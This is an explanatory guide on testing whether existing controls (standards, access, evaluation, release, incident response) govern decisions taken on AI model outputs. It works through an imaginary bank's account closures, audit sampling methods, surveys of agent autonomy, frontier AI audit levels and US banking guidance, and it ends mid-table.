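# How organisations test whether existing controls govern AI decisions and the evidence behind them

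## What the assessment asks

Organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) mostly govern it with processes they already had: written standards, access management, testing, release approvals and incident procedures. An assessment of decision controls examines whether those processes apply when a person or a piece of software acts on a model output, which is anything an AI system produces, such as a score, a recommendation, a draft or a command to another program. A control is a rule, check or technical barrier meant to keep an activity within set limits. The method suits ordinary firms as well as the laboratories that build AI models.

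An imaginary retail bank uses a model to check its current accounts for signs of fraud. The model recommends closing a customer's account. A clerk in the operations team reads the recommendation and clicks "accept", and the account closes that night.

When a bank clerk closes a customer's account on an AI model's recommendation, the assessment should establish who made the decision. The bank may never have given clerks the right to close accounts, only the job of clearing a queue. A manager chose the score above which the model recommends closure, and if the clerk accepts every recommendation, that choice settles each customer's case in advance. What the clerk saw also matters. She may have had a risk score and one line of explanation, but not the customer's transactions or how often past recommendations had turned out wrong. Suppose the bank's supplier replaces the model three months later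 and the clerk's screen looks the same. The bank approved the tool based on tests of the old model, and nobody has said whether that approval covers the new one.

The assessment puts three questions to every type of action that can follow from a model output:

1. Who may act on the output, or refuse to?
2. What evidence reaches that person before they act?
3. Until when does the authorisation hold, and what would end it sooner?

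An authorisation is a named person's dated acceptance that the organisation may use a system for a stated purpose within stated limits. Sheldon Mills, who led a review of AI in retail finance for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator for financial firms, made similar recommendations. In *AI and the future of retail financial services*, Mills (2026) told firms to decide where a human must approve, what the reviewer sees, and how the reviewer's challenges are recorded. He added that one round of assurance is not enough for higher-risk uses, because products, fraud patterns and customers' behaviour change, and a model that tested well at launch can get worse.

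Five existing processes are natural places to look for the answers. Standards are the written requirements, internal or external, and should state who may decide what. Access management gives people and programs their accounts and limits what each account can do. Evaluation tests how well a system performs and how it fails, and should supply much of the evidence a decision-maker needs. Release is the approval that puts a system, or a new version of it, into use, so it is an obvious time to set an end date. Incident response covers detecting a failure, stopping the system and returning it to service, and must establish who can withdraw an authorisation at short notice.

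All five can run properly by their own measures without establishing that a clerk is authorised to close a customer's account. The access team confirms that the clerk is an employee with the correct login. The evaluation team confirms that the model meets its accuracy target, and the release board records its approval of the version in its minutes.

### Capability, permission, authority and accountability

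An assessor who asks "who can close an account?" may get a different answer from each department, because "can" covers several things. Capability is what a system is able to do. Permission is what a computer system lets an account do, whether or not anyone intended it. Decision authority is the organisation's recognised right to turn a model output into an action, or refuse to. Accountability is the duty to answer for the result.

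At the imaginary bank, each one can exist without the others. For example, a general-purpose chatbot on an employee's laptop can read statements and pick out accounts that look fraudulent. It has the capability, but it has no login to the banking system and no recognised right to close accounts, and since it closes none, nobody is accountable for closures.

An old reporting program runs under a shared service account, a login for software, that happens to have permission to close accounts. The program therefore has that permission, but it has no function for closing accounts, no one ever decided that it should close them, and it isn't on any manager's list of responsibilities.

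Next, the bank's risk committee decides that an agent may close dormant accounts from 1 March. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools as well as producing text. On that date, the agent has authority on paper, but engineers have not yet connected it to the banking system, and it still confuses dormant accounts with seasonal ones. It also has no accountability, because a program cannot answer to a customer or a court.

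The head of retail banking is accountable for wrongful account closures, but she has no login for the closure screen and would not know how to use it. Under the bank's rules, a team two levels below her decides whether to close an individual account.

British regulators hold that a firm cannot hand accountability to its software. In a joint statement of 30 October 2026 on agents that act for consumers, four of them said that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the responsibility of the organisation deploying it, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) noted that the FCA also expects a firm to be able to explain who oversees its models day to day and who is ultimately accountable for deploying them. So accountability falls to the firm by default, at least among firms that these bodies supervise, even if the firm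 has never considered the matter. Decision authority has no such default, so if a bank never says who may close an account, the software's settings will determine it, and whoever configured them may not have known they were making that choice.

### When a control covers a question

A control covers one of the three questions when the organisation has named the answer, something enforces it, and a record shows that people followed it. The account closure can fail each of these conditions separately.

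Suppose the bank's procedure requires "appropriate staff" to review closure recommendations. The software lets forty clerks accept them, blocks everyone else, and logs each click with a name and a time. The enforcement and the records are both sound. But an administrator drew up the list of clerks during installation, and nobody with the authority to give them this right ever did, so the bank cannot name anyone who properly authorised them.

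If the bank now rewrites the procedure so that only team leaders may close accounts, but doesn't change the software, the button still works for all forty clerks. The rule is clear and the log is as good as before, but the bank depends on the clerks to remember the rule and choose to follow it. It will learn of a breach only if someone reads the log.

In the third case, the bank corrects the software so that only a team leader can press the button, but the system keeps no record except the account's new status. The control may have worked, but when the customer complains in the spring, the bank cannot prove that it did. It cannot show which team leader approved the closure, what was on the screen, or which version of the model made the recommendation.

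The same three conditions apply to the questions about evidence and duration, so each type of action has nine findings. For evidence, the procedure might require the last ninety days of transactions and the customer's explanation, the software might withhold the accept button until the reviewer has opened both, and the system might store a copy of what it displayed. For duration, the authorisation might have an end date and a list of changes that cancel it early. The deployment system might then reject any new model version that lacks a fresh authorisation, and file each authorisation it receives. A bank could easily do well on the first question and meet none of the conditions on the last.

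National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that some firms fail at the naming stage. The FCA found that they had deployed AI tools before settling who governed them, so when risks emerged there was no clear route for challenging a decision. Coverage is also a modest standard, because a bank can name, enforce and record a foolish rule. A control can also pass a design test, which checks whether it is complete on paper, and still fail an operating test, which checks whether it worked on recent cases.

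### How much authority AI systems hold

These questions become more pressing as people hand more of the work to software. Mills described this handover using five roles for the human, which he credited to Feng and colleagues' *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025). The table lists the roles with his examples, and the last column applies each role to the imaginary bank.

| Human role | What the AI does | Example from Mills | The account closure |
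|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps on demand | Summarises product terms | The clerk asks for a summary of the account, then decides |
| Collaborator | Plans and acts together with the human | Compares savings products, with input from the user | The clerk and the system work through the case together |
| Consultant | Leads, and takes guidance | Builds a plan for switching provider and asks for preferences | The system proposes closure and asks the clerk about the circumstances |
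| Approver | Acts, with human sign-off at key steps | Prepares a transfer for approval | The system prepares the closure and the clerk clicks "accept" |
| Observer | Executes within limits set in advance | Carries out approved actions and logs them | The system closes accounts and the clerk reads a daily list |

Mills expected firms to automate most where a task is routine and easy to reverse, and to keep stronger controls where an action is valuable or affects a customer's outcome. HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業*, a Chinese-language news report, relayed a similar view from Hong Kong's securities regulator, that controls should be proportionate to an application's permissions and potential impact, without requiring a person to approve every output. This leaves each firm to choose the role and record its choice.

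Naming a role is not enough for the written answer, though. In his executive summary, Mills has the AI recommend and the human consultant decide, but in his fuller account the AI leads and the human gives guidance. The clerk clearly holds decision authority under the first description, but it is hard to say who holds it under the second. The approver's role has a similar weakness in practice, since a clerk who accepts everything in the queue is close to being an observer, whatever her job description.

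The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey it ran jointly with the FCA and published on 26 October, is a detailed recent source on what firms do. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gave the main figures. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% used AI. Of the 105 that completed the full questionnaire, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year.

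The full questionnaire also covered how much the agents may do:

- 80% of firms used agents for decision support.
- 46% had agents that could execute actions within predefined rules.
- 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, which need human approval for certain actions.
- 2% had agents with broad autonomy, able to start and carry out actions with limited human involvement at the time.

The shares add up to 150%, so many firms reported more than one kind. Two per cent of 105 is two firms.

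Most of these agents support decisions that people make and execute, and press coverage understandably focused on the 2%. The 46% is at least as interesting to an assessor. When an agent acts within a predefined rule, a person may have exercised judgement only once, when writing the rule. Asking who decided then leads to the rule's author, and the question of duration becomes harder to answer because the old decision still applies to new cases.

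Firms were much more cautious about particular actions. DIGIT reported that no more than 9% expected to use agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes, even counting plans for the coming year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater use AI widely but do not let it decide trades on its own, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese report drawing on the Financial Times.

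These figures are self-reported and describe the participating firms, not the whole sector. In 2024 the equivalent figure for firms using AI was 75%, but the regulators warned against direct comparison because the respondents and the scope of the survey had changed. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) noted that the top ten respondents accounted for 43% of all reported AI systems and 62% of the highly material ones. A percentage of firms counts a small broker and a large bank equally, so "2% of firms" does not show the share of decisions that agents make.

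Other surveys give much higher figures. The consultancy EY (2026) surveyed 1,754 business and government leaders and found that 41% of their organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions, while 21% let them initiate financial transactions. Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) reported on a survey of 3,600 decision-makers at large companies, more than half of whom said their AI could act within defined rules without routine review or finish whole processes with no human approval. Both surveys reached well beyond British finance, and the second included chatbots and older kinds of process automation.

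Differences in definition probably explain much of the rest. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, found in June 2026 that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave the agents autonomy, according to CIO Dive. A breakdown published by the vendor Cognetryx, apparently of the same survey, has 55% of firms allowing limited autonomy under active human oversight, 33% conditional autonomy and 5% high autonomy for critical actions, which add up to 93%. More than half of the "autonomous" group therefore has people actively overseeing the agent, and the 5% in the top category is close to the 2% in the British survey. A firm's report of "autonomy" is of little use to an assessor unless it specifies which actions are autonomous and what role people have in them.

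Lewis Silkin reported that 94% of firms in the British survey had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards and that 84% had a central governance or model-risk forum. A firm can have both without having named who may close an account. As evidence, 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had built themselves, but only 24% did so for systems from outside suppliers, where most relied on the vendor's assurances and the contract. Continued oversight looks weakest. Human approval and review before deployment were common, but only around half of firms reported ongoing monitoring, and a similar share reported periodic review of systems already in use.

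## How a team tests a control

To find out whether a firm's controls cover the three questions, a team takes one decision at a time and works through six steps:

1. Choose one type of decision that follows from a model output.
2. Trace it from the output to its effect.
3. List every control it meets on the way.
4. Test whether each control would work if everyone followed it.
5. Test whether each control did work on recent cases.
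6. Grade the result.

Most of the methods come from financial auditing and computer security.

### Following one decision

The team should choose a single decision, such as closing a current account on suspicion of fraud, instead of a whole AI system. One model may feed several decisions that involve different people and limits, and a single grade for the model would hide those differences. Decisions that could do serious or irreversible harm should come first. Financial auditors set similar priorities under *AS 2201*, the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's standard for auditing a company's controls over its financial reporting. They must focus on the areas of highest risk, and may skip controls whose failure could not plausibly cause a material error.

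The team can trace a decision using the auditor's walkthrough method. In a walkthrough, the auditor follows one transaction from its origin to the company's financial records, using the same documents and software as the staff. At each important step, the auditor asks the people doing the work what the procedure requires of them.

At the imaginary bank, an assessor might pick an account that closed last month. The model flagged it on Monday, a clerk accepted the recommendation on Tuesday, and a program closed the account overnight. The assessor asks the clerk what she does with a doubtful case and what happens if nobody acts on it. The assessor may find that the software accepts untouched recommendations after three days, which no procedure mentions. The PCAOB encourages questions that go beyond the single transaction because they reveal the other kinds of transaction the process handles.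 For example, the assessor might learn that a supervisor can accept two hundred recommendations at once at the end of a quarter.

A team has to trace the decision to its final effect, because stopping earlier may leave people out of the test. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) gives the example of an automated production line with a human quality inspector. Managers can describe the inspector as a separate check on the line or as part of a single system of people and machines, and Manheim and Homewood treat this as a management decision that can affect how the organisation runs the system. If the bank draws the boundary around its model, it will test the model's accuracy and assume that the clerk catches the remaining errors. It has to test the clerk's part as well if it follows the decision to the closed account.

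The list of controls for account closures might include the score threshold, the clerk's login, the requirement that she read the customer's transactions, and a daily report to her team leader. The team also lists any step that has no control.

### Why design and operation need separate tests

In a design test, the assessor checks whether a control would achieve its purpose if competent people with the necessary authority carried it out as prescribed. In an operating test, the assessor checks whether the control is carried out as prescribed, and whether the people doing so have the necessary authority and competence. The PCAOB requires auditors to test both.

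A control can pass either test and fail the other. Suppose the bank requires clerks to confirm that the risk score on the screen is above the threshold. They do so every time and the records are perfect, but the check cannot catch a wrong score. The bank also tells clerks to read ninety days of transactions, which could catch many wrong scores, but the log shows they open the transactions in only one case in five. The bank needs to replace the score check and get clerks to follow the transaction rule.

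The team tests a control's design first because a walkthrough is usually enough to judge it, and sampling dozens of cases is pointless if the check could not have worked. Steps that require human approval deserve particular suspicion. Manheim and Homewood warn that some systems include a person only to tick a box, in a process that leaves no room for judgement. An assessor can start by checking whether there is a reject button and what happens when someone presses it.

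### Examine, interview and test

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a guide to assessing security and privacy controls, Special Publication 800-53A. NIST (2022) issued the current edition, Revision 5, to replace one from 2014. Ross and Pillitteri (2024), in *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information*, adapted its procedures for outside organisations that hold sensitive government information. They describe three methods, which apply to the bank as follows:

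- **Examine:** the assessor reads or analyses documents, settings and records, such as the closure procedure, the list of logins with permission to close accounts, and the log of past closures.
- **Interview:** the assessor talks to the people who set or apply the control, preferably seeing the clerks without their manager.
- **Test:** the assessor exercises the control under specified conditions and compares what happens with what should happen, for example by trying to close a dummy account with a login that should not allow it.

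An assessor needs more than interviews, because a team leader may sincerely say that only she can close accounts when the permissions list has forty names on it. The PCAOB ranks the ways of gathering evidence, from weakest to strongest, as asking people, watching them, inspecting documents, and performing the control again. It does not accept asking alone as sufficient evidence that a control works. To perform a clerk's review again, the assessor would decide the case independently from the evidence the clerk had, then compare the two decisions.

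NIST's procedures break each requirement into determination statements, which are short claims that an assessor can check one at a time. For powerful computer accounts, the assessor determines whether the organisation has defined who may hold them, and then whether the system restricts the accounts to those people. For account closures, the team could write three statements:

- The bank has defined which roles may close an account on a fraud recommendation.
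- The banking system restricts closure to those roles.
- The record of each closure identifies the person who approved it.

These correspond to the three conditions for coverage: naming the answer, enforcing it and recording that people followed it.

The assessor gives each statement one of two findings. "Satisfied" means that the control fully meets the objective. "Other than satisfied" means that there may be a problem, or that the assessor could not get enough information to decide. So if the bank cannot produce its closure log, the assessor records "other than satisfied".

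After a test, someone has to act on the findings. NASA's Office of Inspector General (OIG) examined a system in which the agency's own assessments had graded 11 controls "other than satisfied". NASA had prepared neither a repair plan nor a documented decision to accept the risk, although federal and agency policies required one or the other. Giving every adverse finding an owner and a deadline can make it less likely that a team will leave it unaddressed.

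### How many cases to check

An operating test uses real cases, and the team must decide how many. Suppose it wants to rule out the possibility that clerks skip the transaction check in 5% or more of closures.

Let *p* be the share of cases in which the control fails. The chance that one randomly chosen case passes is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* independent cases all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the team wants a confidence level of *C*, a control this bad should produce a clean sample with a probability of at most 1 − *C*:

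(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 1 − *C*

The team takes logarithms and divides by ln(1 − *p*). Because that number is negative, the inequality reverses:

*n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*)

To be 95% confident that a control fails in less than 5% of cases, the team needs to test 59 cases and find no failures. For 90% confidence, 45 cases with no failures are enough.

A control that fails in 1% of cases would still show no failures in a sample of 59 about 55% of the time. To rule out a 1% failure rate with 95% confidence, the team would need 299 cases with no failures. To rule out a 0.1% rate, it would need 2,995.

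If one of the 59 cases fails, the team can't use this formula. PCAOB accepts that a control can be effective despite an occasional lapse, but a team that allows for one failure needs 93 cases to rule out a 5% failure rate at 95% confidence. It should decide how many failures to allow before it looks at any cases, or it will be tempted to keep adding cases until the result looks good. For anything more complicated, the team should consult a sampling specialist, as GAO's *Financial Audit Manual Volume 1* (2026), a US government guide to financial audits, advises. The team needs less evidence to give a bad grade than a good one, so if nobody reviewed the first ten closures, it can stop there.

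The calculation makes three assumptions. The first is that the team chooses cases at random. It should choose from all closed accounts rather than the approval log, because a closure that bypassed approval would not appear in the log. The second is that the cases are independent. If one clerk accepted 59 closures in a single batch, they are closer to one observation than to 59. The third is that the process stayed the same over the whole period.

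A model update breaks the assumption that the process is stable. The clerks and their instructions may be the same, but the new model could make different mistakes, or its explanations could be so fluent that clerks check less. If 40 of the cases date from before the update and 19 from after it, the team has only 19 cases from the system the bank now runs. Even if the control worked in all 19, the team can rule out only failure rates above about 15%.

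The team may not have to repeat every test after an update. In the 2014 edition of its guide, NIST described targeted assessments that focus on the controls a change may have affected. If the update did not change the login software, one fresh attempt to get past it may be enough, while the clerks' review needs a new sample. Even without an update, a clean result covers only the period tested. The example audit report in the PCAOB's standard includes a warning that controls may become inadequate as conditions change, and that people may stop following them.

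### Rare and severe actions

Samples help little with actions that are both rare and severe. If the bank closes a large employer's main account twice a year, collecting 59 cases will take decades, and one wrongful closure could delay thousands of people's wages. Even when cases are plentiful, if a control fails once in a thousand cases, a sample of 59 will contain no failures about 94% of the time. A history without errors is also weak reassurance. The PCAOB tells auditors to judge a deficiency by the errors it could let through, whether or not any have occurred.

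To test a control, the team has to create a case that should trigger it. It can set up a fictitious employer in a test copy of the banking system, recommend closing the employer's account, and check that the software requires a second approval. It can test reviewers by placing known mistakes among real cases, which is called a seeded-error test. It can test emergency procedures with a stop drill, a rehearsal of shutting the system down. One blocked attempt is good evidence that a software control works, because software normally does the same thing until someone changes it, but one clerk catching a mistake is much weaker evidence that her colleagues would catch it too.

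Deliberate tests can do damage. NIST warned that some procedures may take part of a live system offline or interrupt its normal work. Testing a copy of the system avoids this, but the result applies to the live system only if both have the same settings, so the team should compare the settings first. The team should also vary its methods and timing so that staff cannot prepare for the test. PCAOB requires auditors to vary theirs from year to year.

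### Grading the result

The team records its results in a grid with the three questions across the top and the five processes down the side. The blank version below is for account closures, and the worked assessment of a supplier-payment agent includes a completed one.

| Process | Who may act? | What evidence reaches them? | Until when does the authorisation hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards | Does a rule name the role that may close accounts? | Does it list what the reviewer must see? | Does it set an end date and list the changes that end it sooner? |
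| Access management | Does the software restrict closure to that role? | Can the reviewer open the necessary records? | Does access end when the authorisation does? |
| Evaluation | Usually out of scope, because testers do not assign authority | Do reviewers learn how often the model is wrong? | Do later tests check whether the original results still hold? |
| Release | Did the person who approved the tool have the right to do so? | Which test results did that person have? | Does a new model version need fresh approval? |
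| Incident response | Who may suspend closures? | How does that person learn that something is wrong? | Who decides whether closures may resume? |

Each cell receives one of five grades:

| Grade | What the team found |
|---|---|
| Works in practice | The organisation has named the answer, enforces it and keeps records, and the control passed an operating test |
| Designed but unproven | The control passed its design test, but the team lacks good evidence that it operates |
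| Informal habit | People usually do the right thing, but no rule requires it |
| Absent | The team found neither a control nor a habit |
| Out of scope | The process has no part in answering this question, and the team has written down why |

A control that fails its operating test also counts as "designed but unproven", and the team writes the number of failures in the cell so that nobody mistakes a failed test for a lack of testing. In NIST's terms, only "works in practice" is "satisfied". The middle three grades are all "other than satisfied", but they need different repairs. The bank may only need to test an unproven control further, but it has to formalise a habit and build an absent control.

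An informal habit can work well for years without giving an organisation coverage. Suppose an experienced bank clerk always phones customers before closing their accounts, and catches several mistakes a month this way. No rule tells her to call, the software will close an account without a call, and she keeps no notes. If she goes on leave or the queue doubles, the calls may stop without anyone noticing. The assessor has no records of the calls to sample, and without a rule, a missing call doesn't count as a failure.

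Not every control needs elaborate paperwork. The PCAOB recognises that small companies may have less formal documents, and lets auditors combine interviews with observation or with performing the control themselves. At the bank, the head of operations could send a short email requiring the phone call, and the software could block the closure of an account until the clerk enters the time and result of the call. Once the clerks have used this control long enough to supply a sample, the team can test whether it works in practice.

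### Who should do the assessing

The team that runs a system knows where to look for problems, but it also benefits from a favourable result. NIST defined an independent assessor as someone who can assess a system impartially, without real or perceived conflicts of interest over how the organisation develops, operates or manages it. The assessor can come from another part of the same organisation. An outside contractor may be less independent than a colleague if the system's owner chose the contractor and can influence its conclusions.

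Assessors also need to understand what they are testing. The PCAOB bars external auditors from using the work of people with low competence or low objectivity, however strong they are on the other. It normally expects internal auditors to be more competent and objective than other staff.

A sensible arrangement is for the operating team to trace the decision and list the controls, and for internal audit to choose the sample, run the tests and assign the grades. NIST (2021) intended its procedures for self-assessment as well as independent assessment, so a small firm without internal auditors can still use them. That firm should then ask independent experts to check that the results are complete, consistent and true. An outside assessor is worth the expense when an error could do severe harm, or when customers, insurers or regulators have to rely on the result.

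### Auditing the companies that build AI models

Companies that build the most capable AI models hold much of the information that outsiders would need to check their claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes that independent auditors use confidential information to verify these companies' safety and security claims. Some of its authors work at organisations that already assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so some of the people making the case for auditing are likely auditors themselves.

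The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can support. The access in the table is cumulative.

| Level | Duration | Access | What auditors could still miss | Ready, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Use of several model versions, with safety filters on or off, and limited internal information | Gaps between documents and practice, and deliberate concealment | Already |
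| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the systems' internals, plus test logs, decision records, past incidents and staff interviews | Problems in systems they did not sample, and sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any process or decision | Extremely sophisticated deception and compromised hardware | Possibly early 2027 |
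| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs and short-notice inspections, with several independent audit teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for developers of frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems within about a year of the best available. They recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. The dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 depended on large investments being made soon.

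The difference between AAL-1 and AAL-2 is especially important when assessing decision controls. An AAL-1 auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value and cannot tell whether staff follow the documents, so an AAL-1 audit could rarely justify "works in practice". At AAL-2, auditors read release checklists and decision records, and interview staff about how they make decisions in practice. One sample AAL-2 conclusion is that the company followed its release gate, the approval step before launch, for a particular deployment. The auditor would need an operating test to reach that conclusion.

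Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine whole organisations as well as models, because an auditor can draw the wrong conclusions about a company from accurate findings about its model. They call this an abstraction error and describe several ways it can happen. A company may have an internal tool with broader permissions than the public product the auditor tested. Engineers may change a system's instructions, filters or tools without changing the model, so the test results no longer apply. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still contribute to harm inside an agent that chains many actions together. Good security around a public product is little use if an attacker can steal the model from a poorly protected internal server.

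An ordinary firm can make the same mistake. The bank's fraud model could pass every test while the old reporting program still has permission to close accounts.

Brundage and colleagues estimated, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 audits several million dollars a year. They argue for lower levels where a mistaken audit would do less harm, and expect automation to reduce some costs. A bank checking one decision with its own staff spends much less. At fifteen minutes a case, 59 cases take about fifteen hours, plus the time for the walkthrough and the deliberate tests.

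Companies may also worry that auditors will leak trade secrets or expose security weaknesses. To limit these risks, auditors can work on company premises or on monitored devices, and publish a summary while the board receives the full report. Technical protections are less mature. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that lets both sides keep their information private during an evaluation, but only on small systems outside normal operation.

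A harder objection to answer is that an auditor paid by the company has a reason to please it. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose financial ties, observe waiting periods before moving between audit and industry jobs, and work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. They require payment from another source only at AAL-3 and above, so the conflict of interest remains at the levels they considered achievable soon.

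Financial auditing shows that independence rules do not guarantee good work. PCAOB (2013) reported that in 46 of 309 audits covered by its 2010 inspections, or 15%, the outside firm had given an opinion on a company's controls without sufficient evidence. The controls may have been sound, but the auditors had not done enough to know. PCAOB found these failures because it inspects auditors' work, and Brundage and colleagues want a similar body to oversee the auditors of AI companies.

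## Whether standards and regulations reach the decision

The top row of the assessment grid covers standards. To prove that it controls its AI, a bank may list the laws, regulations and published standards it follows. The assessor has to check whether each one applies to the decision under test, and then whether it answers any of the three questions.

### Checking the scope

A standard may exclude some AI systems, as recent US banking guidance does. For fifteen years, US banks managed the risks of their models under guidance called SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, covers statistical models and some kinds of AI. A footnote excludes AI agents and generative AI, meaning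 systems that produce text, images or code, because both are new and changing quickly. The agencies added that a bank's general risk management and governance practices should determine the controls for anything the guidance leaves out.

If the imaginary bank were American, its fraud score would count as a model under SR 26-2, which defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into numerical estimates. The guidance excludes deterministic, rule-based software, such as the rule that accepts untouched recommendations after three days. It also wouldn't cover a language model that wrote the explanation on the clerk's screen, or an agent that closed accounts by itself. All of these can affect the same closure, but the bank could comply fully with SR 26-2 while examining only the score.

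The guidance is also weaker than what it replaced. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) confirms that failure to follow it will not, on its own, lead to supervisory criticism, although the agencies can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that SR 11-7 called for banks to review each model at least once a year, while SR 26-2 sets no fixed interval. A bank that relied on the annual review to limit how long it used a model now has to set its own date.

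OCC (2026) announced in April that the agencies would soon issue a request for information on model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative AI and AI agents. They do not appear to have issued it by the end of November 2026. According to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*, the FDIC separately asked for comments on how it examines banks' technology and mentioned AI agents in that request.

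The OCC then acted alone, publishing *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its bank examiners, on 4 November. US federal agencies now use "Super Intelligence", or SI, as their name for AI, so an assessor who searches their publications only for "AI" will miss the newest ones. The framework mainly covers the generative systems and agents that SR 26-2 excludes. It suggests classifying risk by the possible consequences, how much agency the bank has given the system, and the degree of human oversight. By that measure, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting.

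The OCC's framework touches on all three questions. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), a bank may document what a system is allowed to do, who or what may invoke it, and when a person must review its work. The bank may do this before deployment and again after a material change, and may write the limits in testable terms. If the system acts outside its approved purpose, examiners may treat this as a control failure even when the result looks reasonable. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) draws attention to whether staff have the information, authority and practical ability to intervene. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* adds that banks should consider keeping enough records to reconstruct significant AI actions.

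These are suggestions, though. Mayer Brown noted that the OCC often wrote "may" and "could", and Steptoe reported that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework. The imaginary bank could borrow the framework's questions, but it could not cite the framework as a rule its clerks must follow.

Examiners may raise the same questions anyway. *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report from 13 October carried by Khaleej Times, cited unnamed sources as saying the three agencies were asking banks how they limit AI agents, approve and audit their actions, and shut them down. The agencies declined to comment.

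### Comparing requirements one at a time

If a standard does apply, the team can compare its requirements with the firm's own. NIST's Interagency Report 8477, from 2024, describes several ways to do this, one of which borrows the language of sets. Let *R* be everything that one of the firm's requirements calls for, and *S* everything that one of the standard's requirements calls for. There are five possible relationships:

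| Relationship of *R* to *S* | Meaning | Does *S* cover *R*? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal: *R* = *S* | Both call for the same things | Yes |
| Subset: *R* ⊂ *S* | The standard calls for everything in *R*, and more | Yes |
| Superset: *R* ⊃ *S* | The firm's requirement calls for everything in *S*, and more | No |
| Intersects: *R* ∩ *S* ≠ ∅, and neither contains the other | They overlap, but each has something the other lacks | No |
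| No relationship: *R* ∩ *S* = ∅ | They have nothing in common | No |

The last column follows from the definitions but is not part of NIST's method. The standard covers the firm's requirement only if *R* ⊆ *S*. Otherwise, the gap is *R* \ *S*, everything in *R* that is missing from *S*.

Under NIST's method, the person doing the mapping also records whether they compared the wording, the meaning or the practical result. This matters because two requirements can use the same word for different things. In a security standard, "authorisation" can mean that a senior official accepts the risk of running a computer system, while at the bank it might mean that a team leader approves one closure.

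To see why "intersects" does not mean "covered", suppose the bank wants its records to explain each closure fully. For *R*, it adopts a list of evidence from Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, who proposed a minimum record for any action by an AI agent that changes something outside the system. For *S*, it uses AU-3, the control in NIST's SP 800-53 that specifies the content of audit records. SP 800-53 is the catalogue of controls that assessors check with SP 800-53A. AU-3 calls for the type of event, when and where it happened, its source, its outcome, and the identity of the people or things involved. One reading of the overlap is as follows:

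| Koch and Wellbrock's item | For an account closure | Does AU-3 require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and scope of authority | The approver's login, and the role that allows her to close accounts | Identity only |
| Policy and decision record | The version of the closure rule that applied, and the result | No |
| State before the action | The score and transactions as they stood when she decided | No |
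| Proposed action in detail | Which account to close, when and on what grounds | Type of event and account only |
| Approval or exception | Her approval, or the code for an override | No |
| Link to the outside effect | The closure's reference number in the main banking system | Outcome only |
| Link between the steps | A trace from the model's output to the click to the closure | No |

AU-3 also requires the time and place of the event, which Koch and Wellbrock's list does not include, so the relationship is "intersects". The bank could comply fully with AU-3, recording that a certain login closed a certain account at 11.40pm, and still be unable to tell the customer what the approver had seen. If its compliance spreadsheet counts every overlap as a match, it will not show this gap.

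SP 800-53 offers a remedy in an optional addition to AU-3, which has a blank where the organisation specifies any further content for its records. If the bank works out for itself which items are missing and writes them into that blank, *R* becomes a subset of *S* and the standard covers it.

Two standards that each intersect with a requirement may cover it together, as long as every item in the requirement appears in at least one of them (*R* ⊆ *S*₁ ∪ *S*₂). The team should check this by listing the items that neither standard covers, because counting matches can count the same item twice. It should also compare each standard with the requirement directly, even if a published comparison shows that the two standards intersect. For example, if the bank's rule contains items *a* and *b*, one standard contains *b* and *c*, and another contains *c* and *d*, the first standard intersects with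 both the rule and the second standard, but the rule and the second standard have no items in common.

### What four texts require

A firm's list is likely to include four texts. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and firms can be certified against it. The NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is voluntary guidance. SP 800-53 was written for US federal systems, but any organisation can use it. The EU AI Act is a law, and the three articles in the table apply to the systems it classes as high-risk.

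| Text | Who may act? | What evidence reaches them? | Until when does the authorisation hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
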